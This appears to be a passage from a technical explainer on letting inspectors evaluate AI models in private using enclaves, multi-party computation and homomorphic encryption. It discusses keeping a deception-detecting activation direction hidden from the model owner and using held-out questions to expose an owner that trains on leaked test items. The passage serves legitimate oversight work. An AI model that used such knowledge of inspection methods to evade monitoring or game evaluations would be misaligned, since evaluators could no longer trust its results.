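Trials of MPC have involved smaller models or no real secrets. TRUCE's MPC runs used only public material. Researchers have also used EzPC, the MPC system in TRUCE, to evaluate a medical-imaging model. Such models typically have millions of weights, hundreds or thousands of times fewer than the language models in TRUCE, and need only one pass per image.

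Combining an enclave with cryptography might suit inspectors who want the enclave's speed but don't fully trust the chip. Bicakci's version would not help them much, because it uses cryptography only to add up the scores and leaves the prompts and weights in the enclave.

Keeping a secret out of the enclave would be more useful. For example, if the inspector has found a direction in activation space that indicates deception, the enclave could run the prompts and produce the activations, and the two sides could use MPC to compute the inner products of the activations with that direction. If the enclave's protection failed, the owner would learn the prompts but not the direction, which is probably harder to replace.

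The inspector could also divide its prompts between the two methods, though nobody has tried this. For example, it could run 950 multiple-choice questions in the enclave and the 50 most sensitive ones under homomorphic encryption on the owner's machine. Those 50 would take about 79 minutes on Llama-3-8B with one H100, at 94.5 seconds each, and nearly three days on a model with 405 billion weights, at a projected 80 minutes each.

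If the inspector instead chose the 50 questions at random, they could help reveal a leak. An owner that broke into the enclave and trained its next model on the other 950 questions would improve its score on those much more than on the 50 it had never seen. The score on the 50 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so only a large difference would be convincing. To reduce that margin to five points, the inspector would need about 300 questions outside the enclave, which would take around eight hours to run on Llama-3-8B.
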